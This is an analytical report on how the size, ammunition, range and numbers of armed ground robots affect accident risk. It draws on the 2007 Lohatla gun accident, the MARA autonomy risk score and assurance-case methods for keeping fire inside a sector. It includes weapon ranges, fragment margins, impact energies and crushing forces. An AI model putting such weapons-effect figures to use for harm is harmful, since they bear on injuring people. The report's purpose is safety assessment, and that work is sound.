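Kinetic energy greatly exaggerates how much more dangerous a heavy vehicle is to one pedestrian, because most of the energy stays in the vehicle. Suppose that a robot of mass m hits a standing person of 75 kg and the two move off together. The person's speed suddenly rises from zero to vm/(m + 75):

- The walking robot gives the person a speed of 1.2 m/s, about that of a slow walk.
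- The tracked carrier gives the person 5.3 m/s, nearly its own speed.
- The combat vehicle gives the person 17.9 m/s, which is also nearly its own speed.

The carrier is so much heavier than a person that further weight hardly affects the impact. A 10,000 kg vehicle moving at the carrier's 5.5 m/s would give the person only about 4% more speed than the carrier does. The combat vehicle hits far harder because it is moving more than three times as fast.

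In the same simple model, the collision absorbs 135 J with the walking robot, about 1.1 kJ with the carrier and about 12 kJ with the combat vehicle. The combat vehicle has 67 times the carrier's kinetic energy, but its collision absorbs only about 11 times as much energy, and nearly all of that 11-fold difference is due to speed.

The harm to one person also has an upper limit, which is death, and the carrier can already kill a pedestrian. A vehicle six times as heavy cannot do worse to that person. Most people hit by a car at 20 km/h survive, but someone knocked down at that speed may hit their head, and a tracked vehicle that does not stop may drive over them. The walking robot is much less likely to kill anyone by bumping into them, although it could knock someone down a flight of stairs.

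Extra mass still matters in four situations:

- A wall does not move out of the way, so the wall and the vehicle have to absorb nearly all the kinetic energy between them. The carrier brings 24 kJ to the wall and the combat vehicle 1.6 MJ, which could bring down part of a house on the people inside.
- Another vehicle is heavy enough for the robot's mass to affect the blow. If the carrier ran into a stationary 1,500 kg car at 5.5 m/s, it would push the car to about 2.8 m/s. A 10,000 kg robot at the same speed would push it to about 4.8 m/s.
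- Crushing depends on weight and on how hard the tracks can push, even at walking pace. With a μ of 0.5, the carrier could pin someone against a wall with a force of up to about 7.8 kN and the 10,000 kg vehicle with up to 49 kN, if their motors were strong enough. Either force could be fatal.
- In a group of people, a heavy vehicle barely slows down after each impact. Hitting one person takes 60% of the walking robot's speed, about 4% of the carrier's and less than 1% of the combat vehicle's.

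The claim that larger machines are more dangerous therefore holds well for harm caused by movement, up to roughly the size of the carrier. Beyond that size, whether it holds depends on what the vehicle hits. In open country with a few scattered soldiers, limiting a ten-tonne robot to 5 m/s would protect them more than halving its weight. In a village street, the robot's weight would still make it a serious hazard at that speed.

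### Rounds fired before correction

When a weapon fires by mistake, the number of rounds is limited both by the time before someone stops it and by the ammunition on board. If the weapon fires at a steady rate r for a delay T, it fires rT rounds, unless its ammunition M runs out first. The number fired before correction is therefore

N = min(M, rT)

where min means the smaller of the two values.

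A gun that fires 200 rounds a minute fires about 17 rounds in five seconds and 200 in 60 seconds. With only 100 rounds aboard, it would run out after 30 seconds, and any further delay in stopping it would not increase the number of rounds fired.

The gun empties its magazine in time M/r. If someone can stop it sooner (T < M/r), a faster response reduces the number of rounds fired, and extra ammunition adds nothing to the harm. Once T exceeds M/r, extra ammunition adds directly to the harm, and a slightly faster response does not help. In Scharre's extreme case, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty, so N equals M.

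The size of the robot mostly affects M. Two hundred linked rounds for a 12.7 mm machine gun weigh about 25 kg, more than twice the Vision 60's rated payload of 10 kg. The same number of 5.56 mm rifle rounds weighs about 3 kg. A small robot could therefore carry enough rifle ammunition to kill many people, but not enough 12.7 mm ammunition for a long burst. A larger robot's extra ammunition is dangerous mainly when correction is slow.

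A steady rate of fire describes a jammed trigger better than a robot that searches for targets. A robot that fires a burst of five rounds at each target and takes 10 seconds to find and attack the next averages only 30 rounds a minute, but it attacks six targets in that time. With 200 rounds, it could attack 40 targets in under seven minutes. Judged by rounds per minute alone, this robot would seem safer than one that fires 200 rounds in a minute into a single bank of earth, but it is probably much more dangerous.

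Requiring human approval for each burst limits how many rounds a robot can fire because of one mistake. If each burst is five rounds, a false detection that an operator wrongly approves leads to at most five rounds. This protection is weaker if the operator has too little information to judge the target, or if a short circuit in the trigger keeps the gun firing after the approved burst.

### How far the rounds travel

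The danger also depends on how far the rounds go and how widely they scatter fragments. Armies publish figures for both so that soldiers can train without hitting anyone outside the firing range. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Range Safety* (2025) sets out a surface danger zone for each type of ammunition, an area that people without a job there must leave before firing starts. The zone's length includes the round's maximum range and, for explosive rounds, a margin for fragments.

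| Weapon and round | Maximum range at sea level | Fragment margin | Similar weapon on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle or light machine gun, 5.56 mm M855 | 2,958 m | None beyond the maximum range | SWORDS |
| 12.7 mm machine gun, M33 | 6,500 m | None beyond the maximum range | THeMIS |
| 40 mm grenade launcher, low-velocity M433 | 470 m | 165 m | CODiAQ (velocity not stated) |
| 40 mm automatic grenade launcher, M430 | 2,037 m | 310 m | THeMIS |
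| 30 mm cannon, high-explosive incendiary | 8,600 m | 175 m | Ripsaw M5 |
| 30 mm cannon, armour-piercing dart | 30,800 m | None beyond the maximum range | Ripsaw M5 |

The last column matches weapons by calibre and type, and the robots may use other rounds.

The fragment margins are large because a single fragment can fly a long way and injure someone, and a training range has to allow for that. They are different from lethal radii. A lethal radius is the distance from an explosion within which most unprotected people would die. The regulation does not give one for these weapons, but for a 40 mm grenade it is a matter of metres, far less than the 310 m margin. A solid bullet has no lethal radius in this sense because it harms only what it hits, although it may ricochet.

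Maximum range mostly increases with robot size in this table, since bigger guns need heavier mounts to absorb the recoil. But even the small SWORDS robot carried a gun whose bullets can travel nearly 3 km. Fragment margins are even less closely related to robot size. The margin for the low-velocity grenade is 165 m, nearly as large as the 175 m for a high-explosive shell from the M5's class of cannon, and the automatic launcher's is larger than either. Each shot from a 66 kg robot with a grenade launcher could therefore be about as dangerous near the point of impact as one from a ten-tonne vehicle with a cannon, although the cannon can fire much farther and could probably fire many more shells.

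Maximum range matters more when a gun points the wrong way than when a robot misidentifies a target. A robot that mistakes a farmer for a soldier aims at him, so the error can only happen where its sensors can see him and its gun can hit him. A gun that points too high by mistake may drop bullets on people several kilometres away whom the robot's sensors have not detected. If it could point in any direction, a gun with a range of 6,500 m could reach anywhere in an area of about 133 km², compared with about 0.7 km² for the low-velocity grenade.

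Limiting how high the gun can point, or changing its ammunition, can reduce its reach considerably without making the robot any lighter. In the regulation's figures for fighting vehicles, keeping the barrel's elevation within 5 degrees cuts the range of the 30 mm high-explosive shell from 8,600 m to 6,000 m, and that of the armour-piercing dart from 30,800 m to 13,300 m over earth. One short-range training round for the 12.7 mm machine gun travels at most 705 m, about a ninth as far as the standard bullet.

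A mobile robot extends its weapon's reach by the distance it can travel before it is corrected. An extra minute of driving adds little to the reach of a cannon with a range of several kilometres, but when the weapon is short-range, the distance travelled during a long delay can add more to the robot's reach than the weapon's range does. At the Vision 60's standard walking speed, CODiAQ could in principle travel about 7 km before its battery ran out, roughly 15 times the range of the low-velocity grenade. The real distance would be lower, because this estimate assumes the robot walks in a straight line without getting stuck.

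### Casualties and the people within reach

Neither the number of rounds nor their range says how many people will be hurt. A hundred rounds fired into an empty field may hurt nobody, while one grenade in a crowded shelter may kill several people. For explosive rounds that land in different places, a rough estimate is

C = N × a × ρ

where C is the average number of people hurt, a is the area in which each round hurts people, and ρ is the number of people per square metre. C cannot exceed the number of people present.

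Suppose, for illustration, that each grenade hurts everyone within 5 m, an area of about 79 m². If ten grenades land among soldiers spaced at one per 10,000 m², they hurt fewer than 0.1 people on average. If they land among people waiting outside an aid station, at one person per 50 m², they hurt about 16. The same robot with the same fault does 200 times as much harm because the people are closer together.

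The estimate leaves out cover, which may protect people in a trench from a burst that would hit them in the open. It also assumes that the grenades land independently of where people are. A robot that aims at people by mistake would cause much more harm, because it fires at where they are even when they are few and far apart. For that kind of failure, the number of targets the robot attacks before it is corrected is a better guide to the harm than the average density of people.

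### The Lohatla accident of October 2007

An accident in South Africa is a partial test of the firing model. It involved an Oerlikon GDF-005, a towed anti-aircraft gun with two 35 mm barrels, which most reports call the Mark V or Mk 5. This was a crewed gun with some automated functions, not a robot, and it did not choose its own targets or leave its firing position.

*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007) is the defence minister's official account to South Africa's parliament. On 12 October 2007, an air-defence battery was firing at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 m away at the Combat Training Centre in Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. Eight guns stood in a line, 20 m apart, each with a crew of four. Two days earlier, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each gun without trouble.

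The guns had an electric mode, in which a computer kept the barrels inside preset limits, and a manual mode, in which the crew aimed the gun and clamped it in position. All of them were in manual mode that day. The gun at the far right of the line stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others continued. When its crew fired again, the gun swung to the left and one barrel fired along the line of guns. The burst killed nine people and injured 15.

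Accounts of the burst differ widely. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported the same speech but gave a much shorter duration. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reported fewer shells over a longer time. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), published the day after the accident, relayed a newspaper story that the gun had fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty.

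| Account | Rounds fired | Duration | Implied rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lekota | 15 to 20 | Under 1 second | More than 900 to 1,200 |
| Mail & Guardian, on the speech | 15 to 20 | One-eighth of a second | 7,200 to 9,600 |
| Engelbrecht | 8 | 2 seconds | 240 |
| Mail & Guardian, on the day after | Hundreds | Not given | Not known |

Reference works usually give the gun's rate of fire as about 550 rounds a minute per barrel. At that rate, one barrel would take about two seconds to fire 15 to 20 rounds and a little under one second to fire eight. The official count is therefore plausible if the burst lasted about two seconds, but a duration of one-eighth of a second is not. The numbers and durations may have been mixed up between the speech and the later reports.

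The story of hundreds of shells conflicts with the official account. It describes five guns instead of eight, and 250-round magazines where the minister gave 137 rounds. It also describes an officer trying to stop the gun. At 550 rounds a minute, a 250-round magazine would last about 27 seconds, which might have left time for such an attempt, while a two-second burst would have left almost none. The official figures are probably better because they came later and included details of the exercise, but they also came from the organisation responsible for the gun.

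With the official magazine size and the usual rate of fire, the model gives N = min(137, 9.2T) rounds for one barrel, with T in seconds. A two-second delay gives 18 rounds, which agrees with the official count of 15 to 20. This is a weak test, because the two-second figure was itself calculated from the round count and the rate of fire. If the crew had taken five seconds to stop the gun, it would have fired about 46 rounds, and after 15 seconds the magazine would have been empty. The official account does not explain why the burst ended when it did, so N is best read as the most rounds the gun could fire in time T, not as a forecast.

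The explosive shells and the direction of fire explain the casualties better than the number of rounds does. The burst hurt 24 people with at most 20 rounds, fired down a line of crews about 140 m long. Mail & Guardian reported that those hit had wounds on their right side, which fits a burst from the right-hand end of the line. If the gun had swung right instead, it would have pointed away from the other crews, and the same burst might have hurt nobody. The gun weighed several tonnes, but its weight did not cause the injuries.

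### The disputed cause at Lohatla

The gun's computerised controls led to early speculation about a software fault. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) quoted Jim O'Halloran, of the reference work Jane's Land-Based Air Defence, who thought a mechanical failure more likely and said the incident was "not a robot gone out of control". He suggested that a shell had jammed and set off the rest of the ammunition, which sent the turret spinning.

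Richard Young, head of defence technology company CCII, had a different suspicion. He told ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times during earlier firing trials. The testers had strung a rope between steel poles to keep the gun from swinging, but it eventually knocked the poles down. He had also heard from others that Oerlikon, the manufacturer, had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. South Africa had automated it anyway, without Oerlikon's help, because of an arms embargo.

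The military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Its main finding was that a connection had broken between a hand-drive lever and the gearbox that turns the gun from side to side (Semono 2008, *Lekota*). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, a sign of a shared fault. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the minister said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it. Army Technology later described the cause as a design flaw.

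A broken connection in the drive would explain why the gun turned while its crew was firing. Recoil from one off-centre barrel would tend to turn a mount that nothing was holding, although the published findings do not cover this. The failure was in aiming, one of the four functions of an armed robot. The crew intended to fire, but the gun no longer pointed where they had aimed it.

Engelbrecht said the board and the police had ruled out both software and human negligence, but Young remained sure that there had been negligence. He said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which keep the gun within a set arc and would also have disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. His objection is compatible with the board's finding, since a broken part may have let the gun swing and missing end-stops may have let it swing too far. But he did not have the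 board's evidence, and it is unclear from the minister's summary whether the stops were in place.

Outsiders had little means of checking. In mid-January 2008, the board had finished its report but the government had not released it, and an opposition party accused the minister of breaking a promise of openness, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). The minister presented the findings to reporters eight days later. The soldiers' union had already asked that independent experts certify similar weapons before the army used them again, according to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007).

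The army stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns while it looked for the cause, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly. The board recommended that engineers inspect and redesign the guns and that the army test them again before returning them to service. End-stops would have addressed the danger more directly, because holding the gun within its arc would have kept the shells away from the other crews without anyone having to react. The gun fired about nine rounds a second, so a person who took two seconds to react would have been too late to prevent most of the burst.

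## Whether one large machine is riskier than many small ones

Only one gun swung out of control at Lohatla, but the army found sheared pins in ten of its 48 guns of that type. The risk from a set of machines depends on how often each one fails and how many there are, as well as on the harm that one failure does. The claim that larger machines are riskier, and so need stronger assurance, makes an assumption about each of these:

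1. A larger machine does more harm when it fails.
2. It fails at least as often as a smaller machine.
3. Armies deploy large and small machines in comparable numbers.
4. Larger machines therefore carry more risk.

If n machines go on a mission, each fails with probability p, and a failure does harm h on average, the expected harm is

R = n × p × h

The conclusion follows from the premises, because a larger h gives a larger R if n and p are no smaller. But suppose a large vehicle does ten times as much harm per failure as a small robot, and an army has 20 small robots for each large vehicle. If every machine fails equally often, the small robots' total expected harm is twice that of the large vehicles.

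### Harm and the chance of failure

Size only partly determines how much harm a robot can do. Above roughly the size of THeMIS, extra mass adds little to the harm a robot can do to a pedestrian, and even a walking robot can carry a grenade launcher.

A machine's freedom to search for targets can matter more than its size. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose location its operators already know or suspect. The Harpy, a small uncrewed aircraft that dives into its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would be more likely to come across a friendly radar, so Scharre gives it the higher damage potential. Yet the Harpy weighs only roughly 135 kg, compared with 360 kg for the HARM.

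The premise about failure rates is harder to judge. A ten-tonne vehicle has room for several kinds of sensor, a second computer and separate emergency brakes, while a weapon uses up most or all of the payload of a walking robot like the Vision 60. An army also has more reason to test an expensive machine thoroughly. But a larger vehicle may have more parts that can break, and software that does more can contain more undetected errors.

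The US Navy's submarines show that money and care can make large machines safer. According to testimony that Scharre cites, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After losing the *Thresher* in 1963, it introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of checks on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost no submarine that had passed those checks, though other improvements in submarines may be part of the reason. Scharre considers it effectively impossible to apply the same standards to all autonomous weapons across many forces and countries. An army might manage something similar for a dozen heavy vehicles, but hardly for thousands of light robots that units lose and replace every week.

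Backup equipment helps less when one event can disable all of it. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had 13 backup generators, and the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of them by flooding the low ground where they stood. A large robot with two computers in one compartment could lose both to the same fire. If the two computers run the same program, they will also make the same mistakes.

Armies and manufacturers have published too little data to show whether large armed robots fail more or less often than small ones, and expert estimates are a poor substitute. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

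### How many machines, and how close to people

Nearly all of the 25,000 ground robots in Ukraine's 2026 procurement plan are far smaller than a Ripsaw M5. Most carry no weapon, so they add more to the risk of collisions than to the risk of shootings.

Some small robots are so expensive that an army may not buy many more of them than heavy vehicles. Skyborne's contract, for example, works out at about 464,000 dollars for each CODiAQ walking robot with two weapon modules, if the price includes nothing else.

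How often the machines meet people matters as much as how many there are. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The Patriots engaged 11 targets, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. But with 60 batteries deployed and coalition aircraft flying 41,000 sorties, a Defense Science Board task force put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were two million, the Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft per million observations. Scharre warns that a weapon with a tested safety rate of 99.99% would still make 200 mistakes over two million encounters.

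The same reasoning applies to a small robot that works among soldiers. A ten-tonne vehicle usually stays outdoors, where commanders can order people to keep well away from it. A walking robot is useful because it can climb stairs and enter rooms, often with its squad close behind. Four people in a 20 m² room are 2,000 times as densely packed as soldiers spread out at one per 10,000 m². One accidental shotgun blast in that room could easily do more harm than a burst of cannon fire across an empty field.

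### When many machines fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault, such as a shared software error, makes many machines fail together. Suppose an army sends out 100 robots, each with a 0.001 chance of failing on a mission. If the faults are independent, as loose wires mostly would be, the chance that at least one robot fails is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%.

If every failure comes from one shared fault, either all 100 robots fail or none do. The chance of any failure is then only 0.1%, but that is also the chance that all of them fail. The table also includes a mixed case, in which a tenth of each robot's failure probability comes from a shared fault and the rest from independent faults.

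| | Independent faults | One-tenth shared | Fully shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one robot fails | 9.5% | 8.6% | 0.1% |
| Chance that three or more fail | 0.015% | 0.021% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Average number of failures per mission | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If each failure hurts one person, all three fleets hurt an average of 0.1 people per mission, but their worst cases are very different. With independent faults, three or more robots would fail on the same mission only about once in 6,650 missions, and the whole fleet would practically never fail. In the mixed case, which adds a small shared component, all 100 robots fail together once in 10,000 missions.

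Shared faults also make it harder to learn from experience. Over 1,000 missions, the fleet with independent faults would have about 100 failures, nearly all of them one at a time, and its crews could learn from the early ones. The fleet with the fully shared fault has a 37% chance of completing every mission without a failure. Its commanders might take such a record as proof of safety, even though the first failure would involve every robot.

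One hundred small robots with a fully shared fault have the same risk as one large machine that fails as often and does 100 times as much harm as one small robot. This assumes that the robots' total harm is 100 times the harm one of them does alone. The total may be lower if several robots fire at the same few people, or higher if one supervisor has to stop dozens of robots at once and reaches the last of them several minutes late.

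Scharre expects a software flaw in one weapon to be present in every identical weapon, so he recommends considering the combined damage potential of all those in use at the same time. For example, a single error caused all eight F-22s in a group to lose their computers at the International Date Line. Identical machines can also share hardware faults, as the sheared pins in South Africa suggest, and a whole unit can fail together if it drives into the same mud or under the same jammer. These risks also apply to ten identical heavy vehicles, so small robots are more exposed only to the extent that armies use more of them.

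Human approval can interrupt some of these failures. Scharre argues that people are idiosyncratic, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake at the same time. This is a good argument for having different operators judge different targets, but it is weaker if the operators have all learned the same habits. An operator approved the shot in the first of the Patriot shootdowns, and an Army investigation later criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". If every operator accepts whatever the software proposes, none of them will catch its errors. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* also concludes that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm.

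### A risk score from 2015

Five German researchers tried to combine many of these considerations in a single number. Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues (2015), in *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems*, wanted to help governments decide when a weapon is too autonomous and too powerful to field. They gave each weapon a score, usually from 1 to 10, for fourteen characteristics in five groups:

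- The physical scores cover the machine's range, speed and how long it can operate without maintenance.
- The armament scores cover the weapon's range, its kill radius and how many times it can attack before someone rearms it.
- The human-control score runs from 1 for a fully piloted machine to 10 for one that nobody can control.
- The information-processing scores cover how much of its surroundings the machine can sense, how many kinds of sensor it has, how well it navigates and how well it distinguishes between targets.
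- The exposure scores cover how easily an attacker could interfere with its communications, given their range, direction and encryption.

The formula adds the fourteen scores and then adds three of them a second time:

MARA = S + H + N + T

Here S is the sum of all fourteen scores, H is the score for human control, N for navigation and T for distinguishing targets. Those three therefore count double. The maximum is 14 × 10 + 3 × 10 = 170. Dickow and colleagues tentatively suggested that any weapon with at least 50% of the maximum, or 85 points, deserved a closer look from regulators. (Their text at one point equates 50% with 90 points, which appears to be a slip.)

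The only ground vehicle Dickow and colleagues scored was the Guardium, an Israeli machine that entered service in 2008. It can reach 80 km/h and carry weapons. Its manufacturer advertised it as fully autonomous, but they took this to mean mainly that it could follow pre-programmed routes, and they assumed that a person controlled its weapons directly. They also scored an imaginary robot insect, tiny and able to fly, that would find people by itself and poison them, probably one at a time.

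| Group of scores | Guardium | Robot insect |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 13 | 9 |
| Armament | 11 | 3 |
| Human control | 3 | 9 |
| Information processing | 14 | 27 |
| Exposure to interference | 19 | 19 |
| Sum of the fourteen scores | 60 | 67 |
| Three autonomy scores, added again | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | 9 + 8 + 6 = 23 |
| Total | 70 (41%) | 90 (53%) |

Of the two, only the insect passes the 50% mark, although the Guardium scores higher for range, speed and every aspect of its weapons. The insect's higher scores for autonomy and sensing more than offset this.

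MARA does not score mass. A ten-tonne version of the Guardium with the same speed, weapons and software would still get 70 points, even though it could crush a house. MARA therefore supports the claim that larger machines are riskier only where they also have more range, speed or firepower.

### Adding scores or multiplying them

In the formula R = n × p × h, a very small harm keeps the risk small unless failures are very common. An additive score doesn't work this way, because high autonomy can offset low destructive power. Suppose the insect could kill one person and the Guardium could kill 16, the low end of the range represented by its score for number of attacks. If each failed on one mission in 1,000, and each failure killed that many people, the expected deaths per mission would be 0.001 for the insect and 0.016 for the Guardium. The insect would have to fail 16 times as often to be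 equally risky.

The additive formula is slightly less crude than this suggests, because some of its scales rise by multiples. Each extra point for the number of attacks, for example, represents roughly a doubling until the top of the scale, so adding points on such a scale resembles multiplying the quantities behind them. But the points for human control don't measure a quantity that can be multiplied, and they count double. Going from 3 to 9 for human control adds 12 points to the total, while going from a single shot to unlimited shots adds only 9.

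The scoring of swarms has a similar problem. Fifty robot insects together score 101 points, only 12% more than one insect, although they could kill up to 50 times as many people. Dickow and colleagues recognised that a swarm is riskier than a single machine, but their formula cannot show how much riskier, and it has no term for the chance that all fifty share a fault.

Better sensors also raise the MARA score. Adding an infrared camera to the Guardium would give it an extra point even if the camera stopped the robot from mistaking a civilian for a soldier. This makes some sense because MARA's creators were concerned about international security and defined risk mainly as military power combined with a lack of human control. But it makes the score a poor measure of accident risk, since a better view of the surroundings usually helps prevent accidents.

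Dickow and colleagues acknowledged that many of their values were estimates, because the figures were secret or otherwise unavailable. They called the 50% threshold "as simple as it is arbitrary" and left the real decision to political debate. They considered their eleven cases too few for definite conclusions. They also cautioned that an anti-personnel landmine, which nobody controls once it is active, was not harmless even though it got the lowest total, 42 points.

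Some individual scores are also questionable. According to the paper, the Guardium can drive for up to 103 hours without stopping. That is worth 6 points on the paper's scale, but the Guardium received 4, the score for machines that run for between one and 24 hours. Correcting this would raise its total only to 72, or 42%. For a weapon close to the threshold, though, a two-point difference could determine whether regulators looked at it. The piloted Eurofighter jet, which the researchers included as a test, scored 83, two points below the threshold.

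### Approaches since 2015

MARA seems to have had little later use, and some of its creators soon took other approaches. In *Autonomy of Weapon Systems* (2016), Alwardt, who had worked on MARA, and Krüger rated human control, the system's intelligence and the complexity of its surroundings on three separate scales, without adding them up. They gave civilian areas the highest complexity rating and identified a simple machine acting on its own in such an area as a possible legal problem. A landmine in a village would therefore stand out on these scales, whereas with an additive score it would be lost among the low totals.

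Two other members of the MARA team, Dahlmann and Dickow, later questioned the idea of measuring degrees of autonomy. In *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), they argued that what matters is which functions the machine supports or takes over, and that it is "completely unclear" how to define individual degrees. Conn and colleagues, in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (2025), likewise hold that calling a system autonomous does not establish whether it is a problem. For instance, few people object to a robot that plans its own path, while many object to one that uses facial recognition to find human targets, yet either capability could raise a total score by the same amount.

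*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision Making* (2021), by the American defence research organisation CNA, is a checklist of 565 possible sources of risk, grouped under 13 headings, that officials can go through before handing a decision to a machine. A checklist cannot rank a large vehicle against a small robot, but a high mark in one area also cannot cancel a low one in another.

A closer match to the risk formula comes from Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, who borrowed a method from climate research. They consider four things:

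- Hazard is the source of possible harm, including the machine's payload and its level of autonomy.
- Exposure is who and what is within its reach, such as nearby civilians.
- Vulnerability is how easily they would come to harm.
- Response is what people have done to limit the harm, for example by fitting a remote shutdown.

Under this approach, a highly unpredictable machine that can do almost no damage may be acceptable in certain conditions. Multiplying probability by harm leads to the same conclusion. Exposure accounts for the danger of a small robot in a crowded room, which neither mass nor MARA does. Blanchard and colleagues say that no framework for assessing the risks of autonomous weapons existed when they wrote, so they evidently did not regard MARA as one. Their own method does not produce a number for any particular robot.

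### Per failure, per machine and per fleet

Whether one large machine is riskier than many small ones depends on what an army counts, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an army has two heavy vehicles and 100 small robots. A heavy vehicle fails on 1 mission in 1,000, and each failure hurts ten people on average. A small robot fails on 5 missions in 1,000, and each failure hurts one person.

| Average number of people hurt | Heavy vehicles | Small robots |
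|---|---|---|
| Per failure | 10 | 1 |
| Per machine on each mission | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Per fleet on each mission | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The size claim holds up best for harm per failure, although a small robot with grenades in a crowded place is a serious exception.

Whether one heavy vehicle is riskier than one small robot depends on failure rates that nobody has published. In the example, the heavy vehicle is twice as risky, but the ratio would reverse if the small robots failed on 20 missions in 1,000.

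A fleet of large machines is not always riskier than a fleet of small ones. The small robots here carry 25 times the expected harm of the heavy vehicles because there are so many of them. If one shared error made every machine of a type fail at once, the small robots would hurt about 100 people and the heavy vehicles about 20. An army that required stronger evidence for heavier machines would check the software in the two heavy vehicles more strictly than the software in the other 100 machines. It would be better to base the standard of evidence for a program on how many machines will run it and which people they will work among.

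## How an assurance case is built and checked

Engineers build an assurance case to show that a robot meets whatever standard of evidence an army sets. The case is a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. Certifiers in aviation, nuclear power, transport, healthcare and defence increasingly ask for one, according to the paper *ACCESS* (2024). *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) traces the modern form to the work of an engineer named Kelly in the late 1990s. An assurance case applies only to a defined task in a defined environment, so a case for a robot that guards a fenced depot does not cover the same robot in a village.

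### The steps

Building a case takes roughly six steps, though engineers often go back and repeat earlier ones:

1. They state the operating conditions, meaning the terrain, weather, people, interference and tasks for which they make the claim.
2. They list the hazards, which are states of the machine that could lead to harm, such as a loaded gun pointing at friendly troops. They can start from an injury and work back to its possible causes, or take each part in turn and ask what would happen if it failed.
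3. They turn each hazard into a safety requirement that someone can check, such as a limit on where the gun may fire.
4. They divide the main claim into smaller claims until a test, proof or inspection can support each one directly.
5. They record the assumptions on which the argument depends, such as the accuracy of a map.
6. They look for defeaters, which are reasons why the claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it.

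Many engineers draw an assurance case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The drawing makes it easier to spot a claim with no evidence beneath it.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) describes a project that derived requirements from hazards for a drone that inspects underground mines. Satellite positioning does not work there, and the drone may lose its radio signal. The hazards included collisions and, at worst, a fire or explosion, so the engineers focused on making the drone retrace its path and land safely after a failure. The same requirement could be dangerous for an armed robot, which might drive back towards its own troops with a loaded gun and nobody in control. The robot would at least have to make the gun safe first.

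A requirement for a whole vehicle is often too broad to test directly. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Measuring that rate on the road would mean driving an unverified vehicle for a very long time. Engineers instead work out how reliable the sensors, brakes and control system each have to be. If any of three parts could cause an accident on its own, each might get a limit of one dangerous failure per three million hours. Leahy and colleagues warn that this method needs to change for machines that plan their own actions, and that checking whether the derived requirements are correct and complete still needs research.

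*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 workshop at which six British regulatory and assurance bodies set out the evidence they would expect for an autonomous inspection robot. They wanted hazard analysis to begin early in design and assumptions about the robot and its surroundings to be stated explicitly. The assurance case should cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, consider foreseeable misuse by operators, and show that operators can intervene. None of the six bodies regulates weapons, but all of these expectations would apply to an armed robot too.

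### A worked example: keeping fire inside a sector

Suppose a tracked robot with a machine gun halts at a firing position. Its commander assigns it the sector between a church and a bridge, each about 500 m away, and an operator marks both on a digital map. From the robot, the church is at a bearing of 30° and the bridge at 90°, measured clockwise from north. The claim is that the robot will not fire outside its assigned sector, meaning that every round leaves the barrel on a bearing between 30° and 90°. The claim does not cover ricochets or the safety of civilians inside the sector.

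The gun's bearing β is the sum of two angles:

β = ψ + θ

where ψ is the heading of the hull and θ is the angle of the turret relative to the hull. The robot's computer measures both with some error, so it permits firing only when the measured bearing is at least a margin m inside each edge of the sector. With a margin of 6°, it permits firing between 36° and 84°. If all the errors together never exceed 6°, no round can leave the barrel outside the true sector. The engineers might assume these limits:

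| Source of error | Assumed limit |
|---|---|
| Heading sensor | 2.0° |
| Turret angle sensor | 0.5° |
| Rotation of the turret between the check and the shot (20° per second for 0.1 s) | 2.0° |
| Robot's position on the map (10 m) | 1.2° |
| Spread of the shots | 0.3° |
| Total | 6.0° |

A position error of 10 m shifts the bearing of a landmark 500 m away by up to arctan(10/500), or about 1.15°, which the table rounds up. The limits are only assumptions until the engineers have evidence for them. The case also needs evidence about the operator's entry and the firing circuit, which have no place in the sum:

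| Part | Smaller claim | Possible evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator entry | The marked sector is the one the commander assigned | Trials with tired operators; a second person checks the map display | Both people have the current orders |
| Map and position | The robot knows its position on the map to within 10 m | Comparison with surveyed points | The satellite signals are genuine |
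| Heading sensor | The measured heading is within 2° of the truth | Comparison with surveyed bearings | Vibration and nearby steel stay within the tested limits |
| Turret control | The gun turns no more than 2° between check and shot, and the angle reading is within 0.5° | Analysis of the software; measurements on the real turret | Nothing slips between the angle sensor and the gun |
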